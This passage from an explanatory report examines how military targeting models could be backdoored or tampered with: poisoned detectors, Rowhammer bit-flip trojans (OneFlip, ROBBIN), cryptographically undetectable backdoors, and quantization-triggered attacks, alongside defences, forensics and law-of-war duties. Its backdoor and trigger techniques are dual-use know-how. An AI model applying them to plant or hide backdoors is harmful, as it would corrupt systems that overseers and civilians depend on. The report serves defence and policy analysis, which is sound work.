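The loss of about one point on the first two detectors would be hard to notice. DINO lost nearly six points, which a buyer could notice by comparing the model with published results for the same design. The same method can also make a detector miss objects with the trigger, and between 97% and 98.5% of them went undetected.

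BadDet+ requires the attacker to control the training itself, not just some of the pictures. The team argues that this control is necessary because earlier attacks on detectors still failed in some cases when the team greatly increased the share of altered pictures. Supplying a finished model may therefore be a more reliable way to backdoor a detector than slipping altered pictures into a public collection.

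A trigger also has to work wherever it appears in the camera's view. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on a trigger that was always in the top-left corner. When they moved the trigger across 144 positions, it succeeded only about 4% of the time on average. They then used a mug as the trigger and trained the detector on it at several angles, sizes and positions. They report that this made the attack 36.62% more effective without reducing accuracy on pictures without the trigger. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports success rates above 98% for single triggers on two YOLO detectors, in tests that included nine real videos with changes of light, angle and distance.

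In one of the attacks that Liu and colleagues studied, a trigger anywhere in the picture changes the label of every object in view. A single object by a road could then change the labels of a whole convoy and any civilian cars beside it. This makes a common object a risky trigger, because people who know nothing of the backdoor may be carrying one. A mug would not work from the air because, at 25 centimetres per pixel, it covers less than a fifth of one pixel. A trigger for a drone would have to be something like a large tarpaulin or a painted roof.

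### Starting from a downloaded model

An attacker can supply a defence company with a finished model without breaking into the company. Liu and colleagues say developers commonly download a detector's trained parameters from the internet and train them further for a new task, because training from scratch takes so much computing power. Military developers have the same incentive. Kongsberg, Rheinmetall and Hensoldt were among the firms behind the comparison by Liezenga and colleagues, which tested such public models on military vehicles.

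The firms ran those models as an experiment, and nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with them. But the comparison shows that defence developers are considering public models, and a developer who adopts one also adopts any backdoor in it.

A military developer normally replaces the class list, so a backdoor that makes the model label a person as a "stop sign" may have no effect once that label is gone. A backdoor that makes the model miss objects doesn't depend on class names, so it would probably carry over more easily. It could make the model miss a tank, but not mistake a bus for one. To cause that error, the attacker would probably need access to the later training, when the developer adds the military labels.

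### One flipped bit in a running model

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a finished model by changing its parameters in the computer's memory. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) describes what its authors call the first complete attack of this kind on real hardware. They used Rowhammer, the memory fault explained in the previous section, to flip ten of a classifier's 2.2 million bits.

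Flipping several chosen bits is difficult because weak memory cells are scarce. OneFlip, which Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) present in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, needs only one flip in a model with 32-bit parameters. Flipping one digit of the exponent can raise a parameter from 0.75 to 1.5, or from 0.094 to 1.5 as in the tank example. These changes are far smaller than the jump to 10³⁸ that wrecks a model, so they have little effect on clean pictures. The team first chose a parameter that one flip would change by a suitable amount, then designed a trigger to activate the feature attached to it. These are the averages for four sets of pictures:

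| Pictures and network | Clean accuracy before | Loss of clean accuracy, in points | Success with trigger and flip | Success with trigger alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 kinds of object (ResNet-18) | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% | 14.26% |
| GTSRB, 43 German road signs (VGG-16) | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% | 4.57% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 kinds of object (PreAct-ResNet-18) | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% | 1.36% |
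| ImageNet, 1,000 kinds of object (ViT-B-16) | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% | 0.65% |

In a test of 1,000 road signs, the backdoor would add one or two errors to the roughly 90 the model already makes. A strong enough pattern can fool a model that has no backdoor, so the last column shows how well the trigger worked without the flipped bit. It did little better than chance, which means the attack depended on the flipped bit.

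The attacker needs a copy of the parameters, about 1,000 ordinary pictures and a program running on the same machine as the model, so Li and colleagues rate the practical risk as low. They also added the trigger to image files, not to an object in front of a camera.

*Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents another one-bit method, SOLEFLIP, but three of the same researchers worked on it, so it isn't independent evidence that the idea works.

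### The bits an attacker didn't mean to flip

The near-perfect results for OneFlip assume that the attack changes only the intended bit. Rowhammer often flips other weak cells in the same page, a block of 4,096 bytes of memory. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, ran OneFlip on three ordinary memory modules and counted all the flips. For a VGG-16 network with 32-bit parameters, which had a clean accuracy of 93.3% before the attack, they found:

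| Memory module | Pages with weak cells | OneFlip: attack success rate | OneFlip: clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1% | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| Micron | 36.7% | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| Samsung | 60.9% | 70.1% | 66.7% |

A backdoor is no longer hidden if planting it lowers the model's accuracy on clean pictures by 18 to 41 points. Roy and colleagues had an interest in showing that OneFlip, the older method, was weak, and they used the same trigger size and position for every method, which may not have suited OneFlip. But the trigger can't explain the errors on clean pictures, which don't contain it.

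ROBBIN, an attack from August 2026, starts from a map of the weak cells in the target's memory. It then places the model's data so that all the expected bit flips together produce the backdoor and do little other damage. In tests on two networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 32-bit and 8-bit parameters, its success rate was close to 90% or higher on all three memory modules. Clean accuracy stayed above 83%, and above 85% for the 32-bit VGG-16.

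ROBBIN is therefore more reliable than OneFlip on real memory but easier to notice. On the smaller network, ResNet-20, it cut accuracy on pictures without the trigger by about five percentage points, or about 50 more errors in a test of 1,000 pictures. A test would find these errors only if it used the copy of the model in memory, because the file on disk is unchanged.

The success rate of about 90% also overstates the effect of the bit flips. The trigger was a patch of 10 by 10 pixels on a 32 by 32 image, roughly a tenth of its area. On ResNet-20, the patch alone produced the chosen label 49% of the time with 32-bit parameters and 62% with 8-bit ones. The bit flips raised these rates to 90% and 95%. An attacker who can put such a large patch in the picture already has a fairly effective adversarial example and may not find the backdoor worth the effort.

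### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, even a careful buyer with unlimited access to the parameters could not always find a backdoor, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

They consider a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier that answers +1 or −1. An honest company returns a classifier h. A dishonest one returns a classifier h̃ and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that reverses the answer:

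$$\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm that runs in a feasible time can tell h̃ from h appreciably better than by guessing. A feasible running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

The first proof covers an inspector who can only send inputs to the model and see its answers. It uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. To find such an input without the secret key, an inspector would have to forge a signature.

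This construction can add a backdoor to any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. But someone who reads the parameters might recognise the part that checks signatures, because the construction does not disguise it.

The second proof covers an inspector who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer of cosines:

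$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The training method, called Random Fourier Features, draws the numbers in g and b at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the weights w. The dishonest company runs this method faithfully on the customer's data but tampers with the random numbers. It picks a secret vector k and draws each g so that the product g · k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

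The numbers look random in every direction but one. Finding that direction is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that these problems are hard, an assumption cryptographers also rely on for encryption that should withstand quantum computers.

### How far the proof reaches

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a narrower result than they claim in their summary, where they write that detecting backdoors in classifiers "is impossible." Their proof that an inspector with full access would miss the backdoor covers only networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer parameters, either the cosine network or a similar one that relies on a different assumption. A drone's detector has many layers, and training adjusts all of them. The researchers call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether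 such a backdoor would survive that adjustment.

The researchers did not prove that every backdoor is undetectable. They expect that known statistical methods could usually find traces of backdoors planted by altering the training pictures. The proofs also deal with exact changes to the numbers in an input. Adding a secret vector to an image file is simple, but painting it on a lorry so that a moving camera records nearly the right numbers is harder. The signature version could tolerate some noise if the attacker added error-correcting codes.

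Another weakness of the cosine backdoor is that anyone who obtains an ordinary input and its altered version can subtract one from the other to get the key, then reverse the model's answer on any input. The signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness, because seeing old examples doesn't help anyone make a new one.

Kaneko proved a limit on what an attacker can hide by altering training data. If a model learns the secret rule for recognising a trigger only through the labels of its training examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too complicated to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way. Kaneko's experiments on four language models were consistent with this, but he did not test vision models.

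A defender with 500 pictures with and without the trigger could recover a backdoor that the attacker had planted with 500, but a defender who has never seen the trigger has no such pictures. The pictures might come from testers who try to break the model, or from studying a past failure. The result doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses the random numbers or writes the parameters directly, and a company that supplies a finished model can do both.

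### Signed files and records of origin

Digital signatures, which can be used to hide a backdoor, can also protect a model file from tampering. The developer computes a hash of the finished file and signs it with a secret key. The aircraft's computer checks the signature with the public key and loads the file only if it matches. This blocks a file that was altered on a server or a maintenance laptop, unless the attacker has also stolen the secret key or can disable the check.

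A valid signature shows only that the file is the one the developer signed. If the developer started from a backdoored public model, the file will pass the signature check with the backdoor still in it. Signing also doesn't protect against OneFlip or ROBBIN, which change the parameters after the computer has loaded them.

Records of origin cover the earlier stages. They list the public model a developer started from, the training images, and who ran the training and on which computers. If someone later finds a backdoor in a public model, the records show which weapons use models built from it. But a dishonest supplier can falsify the records.

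In principle, a supplier could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those was enough for their attack. The customer could supply the numbers, or several servers could generate them together, which works as long as at least one server follows the protocol. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The proof also helps only a customer who can specify the data and the method, which an army that hires a company for its expertise usually can't do.

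### Scanning for triggers

A scanner tries to work out the trigger from the model. For each label, Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner, searches for a small pattern that makes the model give that label to any picture. Suppose it must change about 100 pixels to make the model label any vehicle a "bus", "car" or "tank", but only eight to get "civilian truck". That much smaller number suggests a backdoor that makes the model output "civilian truck".

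This kind of scan can find a backdoor that an attacker planted during training, especially if the trigger is small and simple. It is less suited to a trigger such as a mug seen from many angles, which has no single pattern of pixels. Kaneko reconstructed moderately complicated rules from the output of an existing method for recovering triggers, but more complicated rules required more examples.

Fewer backdoor defences exist for detectors than for classifiers. Dunnett and colleagues know of only one method designed to remove backdoors from detectors, and it works only on designs such as Faster R-CNN, which first propose regions and then label them. Another method detects triggers in incoming pictures by changing the background and checking whether the confidence for an object stays unusually steady, which tends to happen when the trigger determines the label.

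No scan of the model file can detect a backdoor that an attacker adds by flipping a bit in memory after the model has started running. Reloading the model from disk removes the backdoor, as it does other such bit flips, so an attacker would have to start again if the system reloaded its model before each mission. Li and colleagues note that an attacker could also flip the bit between periodic checks of the copy in memory.

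Defenders can also use the attacker's map of weak cells. Roy and colleagues kept the model's data out of every memory page known to contain such cells. On the Micron module, this restored ResNet-20's clean accuracy to 91% and cut the attack success rate to what the trigger achieved alone. However, the model can't use between 7% and 61% of the pages, depending on the module.

### Retraining

Further training changes the parameters, which can weaken a backdoor and also disrupts attacks that depend on flipping a particular bit. Li and colleagues retrained their four models for five passes through the data, then let the attacker try neighbouring bits of the same parameter. The average success rate fell to 13% on CIFAR-10 and to about 5% or less on the other three datasets, but the best combinations of bit and trigger still worked at least 98.9% of the time.

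The average is probably closer to what a real attacker would achieve. The team could measure every combination, but an attacker without the new parameters would have to guess which one still worked or try them on the running model. An attacker with the updated file could plan the attack again.

A malicious supplier can make a hidden trigger survive retraining. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rebuild a neural network so that it gives exactly the same answers but ordinary training no longer changes it. In the rebuilt network, the slope of the loss is zero for every parameter, whatever the new training data, so each update is zero. The rebuilt network is similar in size to the original and has one more layer.

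A developer who tried to teach such a model to recognise tanks would soon notice that it learned nothing. The danger is greater if only the backdoor resists training while the rest of the model learns normally. According to the paper, most natural versions of the signature backdoor already resist training, so successful retraining isn't evidence that a backdoor is gone.

A defender can sometimes stop a backdoor from working without finding it, by adding random noise to several copies of each picture and averaging the model's answers. This works when the trigger is much fainter than the noise. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it makes the answers stable against small changes to the picture, but an attacker can respond with a stronger trigger. Noise heavy enough to hide a trigger such as a painted roof would probably hide the vehicle too.

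### Comparison with an independent model

A second model, trained separately, is unlikely to respond to the same trigger. If both models are right on 95% of clean pictures and make their errors independently, they disagree on about 9.5% of those pictures. If the backdoored model labels 99% of tanks with the trigger as civilian trucks and the other model correctly labels 95% of them as tanks, they disagree on about 94%. The system can use this disagreement to flag a tank even if no one knows about the backdoor.

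Checking one model against another works only if the two are independent. If both started from the same downloaded file, or were trained on the same altered pictures, they may share the backdoor and give the same wrong label. Many teams train on MS COCO, so models from two different suppliers may not be independent enough. The second model also needs its own computing time, which is limited on a small drone.

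Bit flips that ruin a model's accuracy set off this kind of alarm almost constantly, as Abumandour and colleagues found with DeepDyve. A backdoor would set it off only when the trigger appeared, and an analyst who had already dismissed dozens of ordinary disagreements that day might dismiss that alarm too.

A disagreement also doesn't show which model is wrong. A weapon that selects its own targets could hold fire whenever the two models disagree. That would protect a civilian truck if a backdoor made one model classify it as a tank. But an attacker could still use a backdoor to protect a real tank, because the weapon would hold fire then too.

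## What an attacker would gain, and how hard it would be against a fielded weapon

Someone able to alter an enemy targeting system's parameters might want to blind it, hide their own vehicles from it, turn it against civilians or allied troops, or make its owners stop trusting it. The most plausible way to do this is through a supplier's model file or an update server, since a drone already in flight would be nearly impossible to alter. Camouflage and decoys are usually cheaper, but each protects only one place or vehicle, while an altered file can affect a whole fleet. No one is publicly known to have altered the parameters of a fielded military system.

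### Blinding the system

Flipping a few bits in a network's biases, the constants it adds to its sums, can wreck a classifier, and so can overwriting the parameter file with random numbers. Staff using a decision-support system would quickly notice the failure and could go back to watching the video themselves. The attacker might gain a few hours, which would matter mainly right before an offensive. Anyone who can overwrite the parameters can usually also delete them or shut the computer down, with much the same result.

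A smaller loss of accuracy could last longer. If recall fell from 90% to 60%, operators might blame the weather, since Maven's published accuracy also falls steeply in poor visibility. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a study from the US government's Sandia laboratories, lists degraded accuracy, slower processing and floods of false positives among the effects that intruders in AI systems now seek. The benefit is mainly military, because politically the attacker can do little more than embarrass the army that bought the system.

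### Hiding the attacker's own vehicles

An attacker could hide army trucks by lowering the constant that the network adds to the "military truck" score. In the first section's example, "military truck" scored 3 and "civilian truck" scored 2. Lowering the constant by 2 would reduce the "military truck" score to 1 and change the label to "civilian truck". The same would happen to every army truck whose "military truck" score leads by less than 2, so a test on pictures of army trucks would reveal the change.

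A backdoor would be harder to notice, but the attacker would have to put the trigger on every vehicle. Smith and Ingram cite Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), who made simple changes to a face recognition network's weights so that it failed only on particular people. A similar change for vehicles would need no marking, but it would probably be harder than for faces, since two T-72s look much more alike than two faces do.

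Human review gives almost no protection against an attack that makes the system miss tanks, because reviewers check what the system flags. They would find a missed tank only if they also looked at a sample of unflagged video. The attacker's army benefits for as long as the change stays secret, so the attacker has no political reason to reveal it.

### Turning the system on civilians or allies

Raising the same constant makes the system label more civilian trucks as military. In the district from the first section, which has 9,900 civilian vehicles, raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 5% increases the number of false alarms from 99 to 495. Reviewers then have 585 flagged vehicles to check instead of 189, which at half a minute each takes nearly five hours instead of about an hour and a half.

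If the reviewers wrongly approve 2% of the false alarms, the number of civilian vehicles approved for attack rises from about two to about ten. If the extra work doubles their error rate, the number reaches about 20. They would catch most of the obvious errors, such as a bus labelled as a missile launcher, but would be less likely to catch a civilian Kamaz truck labelled as an army one, because the picture is ambiguous.

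They would probably also notice that the number of alerts had tripled. An attacker who wanted to cause a particular wrongful strike would therefore do better with a backdoor, because the reviewer would see one plausible alert instead of hundreds of doubtful ones.

If an attacker secretly caused an AI targeting error, the weapon's owner would get the blame, at least at first, and the attacker would benefit from the political pressure that followed. After the school strike at Minab, 46 Democratic senators and then more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon demanding answers, Military Times reported. The House members asked whether AI had identified the school as a target. Nobody has alleged sabotage at Minab, but the letters show how much pressure a suspected AI error can create.

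However, a weapon often operates over territory where the attacker's own people live. A government that made an invader's drones attack civilians there would be killing its own citizens, and would face a far worse scandal if anyone found out. A third country, or an armed group with no ties to the local population, would have less reason to hold back.

Allied troops may be a more attractive target. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) describes a fictional case in which software labels an allied convoy in unmarked vehicles as hostile with 92% confidence. The operators accept the label, but another intelligence team stops the strike at the last moment. Poor training data causes the error in this case, but sabotage would have the same political effect. The article predicts that a completed strike would lead allies to halt joint operations and review intelligence sharing. It also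 says that the Patriot shootdown of a British jet in 2003 caused months of friction between the allies.

### Making the owners stop trusting it

An attacker who wants the owners to stop using a system needs it to make obvious errors. For example, the model could label every vehicle "bus" for an hour, then work normally once the software reloaded it. Even if nobody died, commanders might not rely on the system for the next operation. Targeting the enemy would then take longer, and politicians who already opposed military AI would have a new argument.

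Switching off a model could save civilian lives if the model had been mislabelling many trucks, or lead to more civilian deaths if it had been warning crews about people near a target. Publicity about sabotage can also help the system's owner, who can then blame an enemy for the software's own errors.

### Four ways in

The laboratory attacks on running models start from conditions that a military attacker may not be able to reproduce. Roy and colleagues assume an attacker who has an ordinary account on the victim's computer, knows the model, has mapped the weak cells in that computer's memory and can influence where the model's data goes. These conditions apply very differently to four places where a targeting model might be:

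| Where the model is | Who could alter it | Can the attacker share its processor? | Can the attacker read the parameters first? | What the change affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-based decision-support system | An insider, or an intruder with a stolen account | Possibly | Only with further access | Everyone who uses that server |
| Supplier's model file | An employee, or an intruder in the supplier's network | No need | Yes | Every weapon that receives the file |
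| Maintenance depot | A technician, or malware on an update computer | No need | Yes, unless encryption prevents it | The weapons serviced there |
| Disconnected drone | Someone who handled it before launch | Only with a program already on board | Only from another copy | One drone |

The cloud system most closely resembles the laboratory setup. Roy and colleagues consider their attack most relevant to services that load a model once and run it for a long time, as a targeting platform might. But a classified military cloud doesn't rent space to outsiders, so the attacker would first need an insider or a stolen account. Someone with an administrator's account could simply replace the model file instead of flipping bits.

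At a supplier, an attacker can choose a change, test it and let the supplier sign the result. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and that more were still being found a year later. These files ran harmful code when someone loaded them. They are not known to have changed any labels, but code running on a developer's computer could alter the models stored there. In late 2022, attackers also published a harmful package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. By default, the standard installer chose the false package, which stole usernames and files.

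Converting a model to 8 bits for a small computer such as the Jetson gives a malicious supplier another opportunity. Smith and Ingram cite several papers on attacks that stay dormant in an object detector until someone converts it. These attacks exploit rounding. With a scale factor of 0.01, conversion rounds a parameter of 0.006 up to 0.01, an increase of 0.004. Suppose an attacker arranges for 1,000 parameters that feed the "military truck" score to round up by this amount. If each multiplies a feature with a value of 1, the score rises by four points. A buyer who tested only the 32-bit version would see nothing wrong, so buyers should test the converted model on the computer that will run it.

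The Pentagon has raised the possibility that a supplier could tamper with a model in its dispute with Anthropic, whose language model it used in Maven. Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* quotes a court filing in which the Pentagon argued that the company could disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour "before or during ongoing warfighting operations". Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's reply that it has no "kill switch", that it cannot see the model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon can test models first. If Anthropic is right about deployment, it could not interfere during an operation. Testing beforehand is weaker protection, because it can miss a backdoor. Neither filing concerns a vision model, and the Pentagon's argument was about what Anthropic could do, not something it had done.

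A technician at a depot can reach the weapons directly, although a signature check may block an altered file. Encryption doesn't always keep the parameters secret from someone with physical access. Smith and Ingram describe an attack that recovers an entire model from the unencrypted traffic between a computer and its graphics card.

A disconnected drone meets almost none of the laboratory conditions. It runs no programs from outside users, its flight is short, and the next launch can load a clean copy of the model. An attacker could install a program before take-off to flip bits in memory, but anyone with that much access could probably replace the model file instead.

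### Cheaper ways to fool a sensor

An army that only wants to hide may not need much of this effort. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded that patterns designed to hide objects from military AI are infeasible in most cases. They filmed a Jeep from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet and designed patterns using full knowledge of three detectors. Adding the patterns to the images digitally cut detection rates to nearly zero, but printed patterns on the real Jeep stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve them.

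The team estimated that a pattern would have to be at least as big as a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft watch the ground. Even a pattern that worked in 99% of frames would fail about once every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames a second, which is often enough for software to track a moving vehicle.

The study also suggests that an attacker may be able to do most of the same damage without stealing the parameters. The team attacked a small classifier of everyday pictures that was normally 73% accurate. Attacks using the parameters reduced its accuracy to 8%, while attacks made without knowing the parameters, the training data or the network's structure reduced it to 18%. The pictures were tiny and the team edited them directly, so the gap could be wider in the field. Zhang and colleagues still advise the US military to prioritize protecting parameters and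 training data.

Crude methods sometimes work better than calculated ones. In a test on software that identifies speakers by voice, a calculated distortion lowered accuracy from 82% to 70%, while lowering the recording's sampling rate cut it to 32%. The comparison is unfair to the calculated distortion, which was designed to fool a different kind of software. In a simulated radar test, adding small metal reflectors to vehicles lowered a detector's average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining brought it back to 56%, so a crude method may work only until the other side notices it and retrains.

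Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. This is his estimate, not a measurement, and he thinks the software works better in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. If he is right, ordinary camouflage already hides more than half the targets, and altering the model's parameters could help hide only the rest. Jamming can also cut an operator's video link without any change to the model, but it does little to a drone that selects its own target.

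An attacker who wants a strike on civilians may also be able to cause one more easily by planting an intelligence report. The planted report could lead analysts to the wrong vehicle, as a report about a white Corolla did in Kabul, and planting it would require no knowledge of neural networks.

The RAND study is much weaker evidence about altered parameters, because it leaves out both false positives and attacks through computer networks. It excludes network attacks on the grounds that an intruder could do more destructive things than mislead a model. That is true, but a quiet change to the parameters may last for months because it attracts less attention than destruction does. Smith and Ingram argue that, for someone who already has access to the computers, attacking the AI component is often more practical than calculating deceptive images. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under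 Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on AI.

Recent work has not settled how serious the danger is. DARPA's *SABER* describes a programme to build a team that will test American battlefield AI by attacking it. According to the agency, nobody has demonstrated the laboratory attacks in operational settings, so the risks to fielded systems "remain largely unknown". The team will combine cyberattacks with physical methods. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the team will receive different amounts of information about the systems, to measure how much access matters. The team must also consider several sensors at once, such as a drone's colour and thermal cameras. BAE Systems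 won a $3.9 million contract for this work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), but no test results are public.

### One file in many weapons

The best reply to the sceptics is that a supplier may copy one altered model into thousands of weapons, whereas an army has to put a net over every truck it wants to hide. If 20 districts like the one above all used the altered model, the increase from 1% to 5% would produce 7,920 extra false alarms. *Algorithmic Fratricide* contrasts the 2003 failure, which involved a single Patriot battery, with a faulty model today, which would fail on every machine running it.

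The trend towards common platforms increases this risk. According to Military Times, a Pentagon memo of March 2026 made Maven an official programme and pushed for all branches of the US military to adopt it by September. Wider adoption gives an intruder more reason to attack the platform's suppliers, although its users may not all run the same vision model.

Wide distribution also makes a crude change easier to discover, because thousands of users can notice the same errors. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a software update can reach the field within hours once engineers have a fix. The attacker therefore gains most by spreading a backdoor. Using models from several independent suppliers limits the damage but requires maintaining all of them.

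### The nearest public cases

The closest known incident, in July 2025, involved "1001", firmware (the software built into a device) that a group of Russian developers distributes to adapt consumer drones for the war in Ukraine. According to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*, unidentified hackers breached the distribution servers, displayed false messages on operators' terminals and then disabled the system. The developers called the risk of malicious code "extremely low" but advised operators to disconnect their terminals.

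The firmware had been installed on almost 200,000 drones by that March, according to SC Media's *Cyberattack compromises Russian war drone firmware developer*. It helps drones resist false satellite-navigation signals and, according to an analysis published by Tufts University, also hides the drones from detection tools. None of these accounts describes a vision model in it. The developers' statement is weak evidence that the firmware was intact, because they had a motive to reassure users. The incident does show that an intruder can reach a server that supplies a huge fleet, and can disrupt the fleet's use just by raising suspicion that the firmware was altered.

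Two other claims also involve disruption. Kyiv Post reports that Ukrainian military intelligence shut down servers behind a "friend or foe" function for Russian drones. In July 2025, hackers said that an attack on the drone maker Gaskar would keep thousands of drones from the front. The Record could not verify this, and the company admitted only to "an attempted attack". Neither group of attackers claimed to have made a drone choose the wrong target.

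The lack of a public case is only moderate evidence that nobody has altered a targeting system's model. Attackers who did so would lose their advantage by revealing it, whereas hackers who shut down a factory can boast about it at once. The victim may also want to keep the attack secret, or may never discover it.

### Telling sabotage from ordinary error

A single wrongful strike is very weak evidence of tampering, because unaltered models make errors too. If one system in 1,000 has altered parameters and produces five times as many false alarms as each of the others, it produces five for every 999 of theirs. The chance that a given false alarm came from the altered system is then about 0.5%.

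A sudden rise in false alarms is better evidence of tampering, but snow or a new type of civilian truck could also explain it. Staff can rule out such causes by running the same stored pictures through the system every day. If the system labels them differently, the model, the software or the computer has changed. This check would still miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't in any of the pictures.

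After a strike, an investigator would need the camera image, the stored model file and, if possible, a copy of the computer's memory made before anyone switched it off. Comparing these with the version that the supplier released narrows down the causes:

| Finding | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The stored file differs from the released one | Someone altered or replaced it, or the storage is faulty |
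| The parameters in memory differ from the stored file | Bits flipped, by accident or through an attack |
| Everything matches, and the released model gives the same wrong label | An ordinary error, or a backdoor planted before release |
| Everything matches, but the released model gives the right label | The fault lies elsewhere, for instance in the display or the target database |

The positions of flipped bits in memory can help show why they flipped. Roy and colleagues found that after enough repeated access, the pattern of flips on a memory module becomes reproducible, so an investigator could run Rowhammer on the same module and see whether the same bits flip. Roy and colleagues put the share of weak cells, those prone to these flips, at only about 0.05%, so an accidental flip would land on one about one time in 2,000. If several changed bits were all in weak cells, that would point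 strongly to an attack.

Recognising a backdoor planted before release is harder. The investigator can edit a suspicious detail, such as a stripe on a truck's roof, out of the picture and see whether the label changes. If it does, the stripe caused the error, but a model nobody tampered with may also have learned to rely on an accidental cue. Records of the training images could show whether someone had added striped trucks with false labels. Without such records, it may be impossible to tell a planted backdoor from an accidental cue.

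*Algorithmic Fratricide* recommends tamper-proof logs of sensor data and model inputs, so that investigators can tell whether the model, the sensor or the procedure failed. A disconnected drone that explodes destroys its own log, and whoever launched it may have only the file they loaded. Proof of tampering also doesn't identify the culprit, who may have used a stolen account or signing key. An army that has killed civilians has a motive to blame sabotage. Its claim would be more believable if it let outsiders compare the model's hash with one the supplier recorded before the strike.

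## What the laws of war and military testing rules require

The laws of war require an attacker to verify a target and take care to spare civilians, but they set no minimum level of certainty. Pentagon policy also requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons and protection against tampering. In September 2026, states negotiating under a United Nations weapons convention agreed on principles for such weapons, and in November they allowed two more years to turn those principles into an instrument that may or may not be binding. None of these rules is known to limit how often a system may mistake civilian objects for targets, or to require checking that a model's parameters have not been altered.

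### A bus labelled as a missile launcher

The main treaty on how armies may fight is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel and Turkey are not parties. Even so, many of its rules bind every state as customary law.

Suppose a drone is watching a road far behind the front, and its software labels a bus "missile launcher" with 80% confidence. Article 48 requires the warring parties to distinguish civilian objects from military objectives at all times and to direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, a missile launcher is a military objective by its nature, but a bus is a civilian object unless its location, purpose or use makes it a military objective, for instance if it is carrying soldiers to the front.

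A missile fired at this bus would therefore hit a protected object, but that alone doesn't prove that the attackers broke the law. Several states, including Britain and Germany, declared when they ratified the Protocol that commanders have to base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Whether the attackers broke the law then depends largely on what they did to check the label.

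Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it is not. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. If the drone can safely stay overhead for five more minutes, an analyst may see the bus pull in and passengers get off, so an attack without that second look would be hard to defend. If a launcher has just fired from the same road and may fire again within a minute, less checking is feasible. A decision based partly on the same 80% could therefore be lawful in the second case but unlawful in the first.

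The people who launch a weapon that selects its own targets have to meet these duties before anyone has seen the bus. They could keep the weapon away from bus routes, limit its flight to a few minutes, or make it hold fire when two models disagree. Lawyers dispute whether the "attack" in Article 57 is the launch or each strike that follows. If it is each strike, someone may have to be able to intervene between strikes.

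Article 36 applies even earlier, when a state develops or buys a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances, but the article doesn't prescribe a method or oblige the state to publish the result. A reviewer could reasonably ask how often the model labels buses as launchers, but the article doesn't require it. The review covers only the version of the weapon that the reviewer examined. If someone later changes the parameters, the army is using a model that no lawyer has assessed, and it may not know that the model has changed.

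### Why 80% confidence doesn't settle the doubt

Article 52 sets a rule for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If there is doubt whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

The rule applies to a bus that an analyst recognises as a bus but suspects of carrying troops. It applies less clearly when the analyst is unsure whether the vehicle is a bus or a missile launcher, because a launcher has no normal civilian purpose. The duty to verify in Article 57 covers that uncertainty. Under Article 50, people are also presumed to be civilians if their status is in doubt, which protects the driver and passengers.

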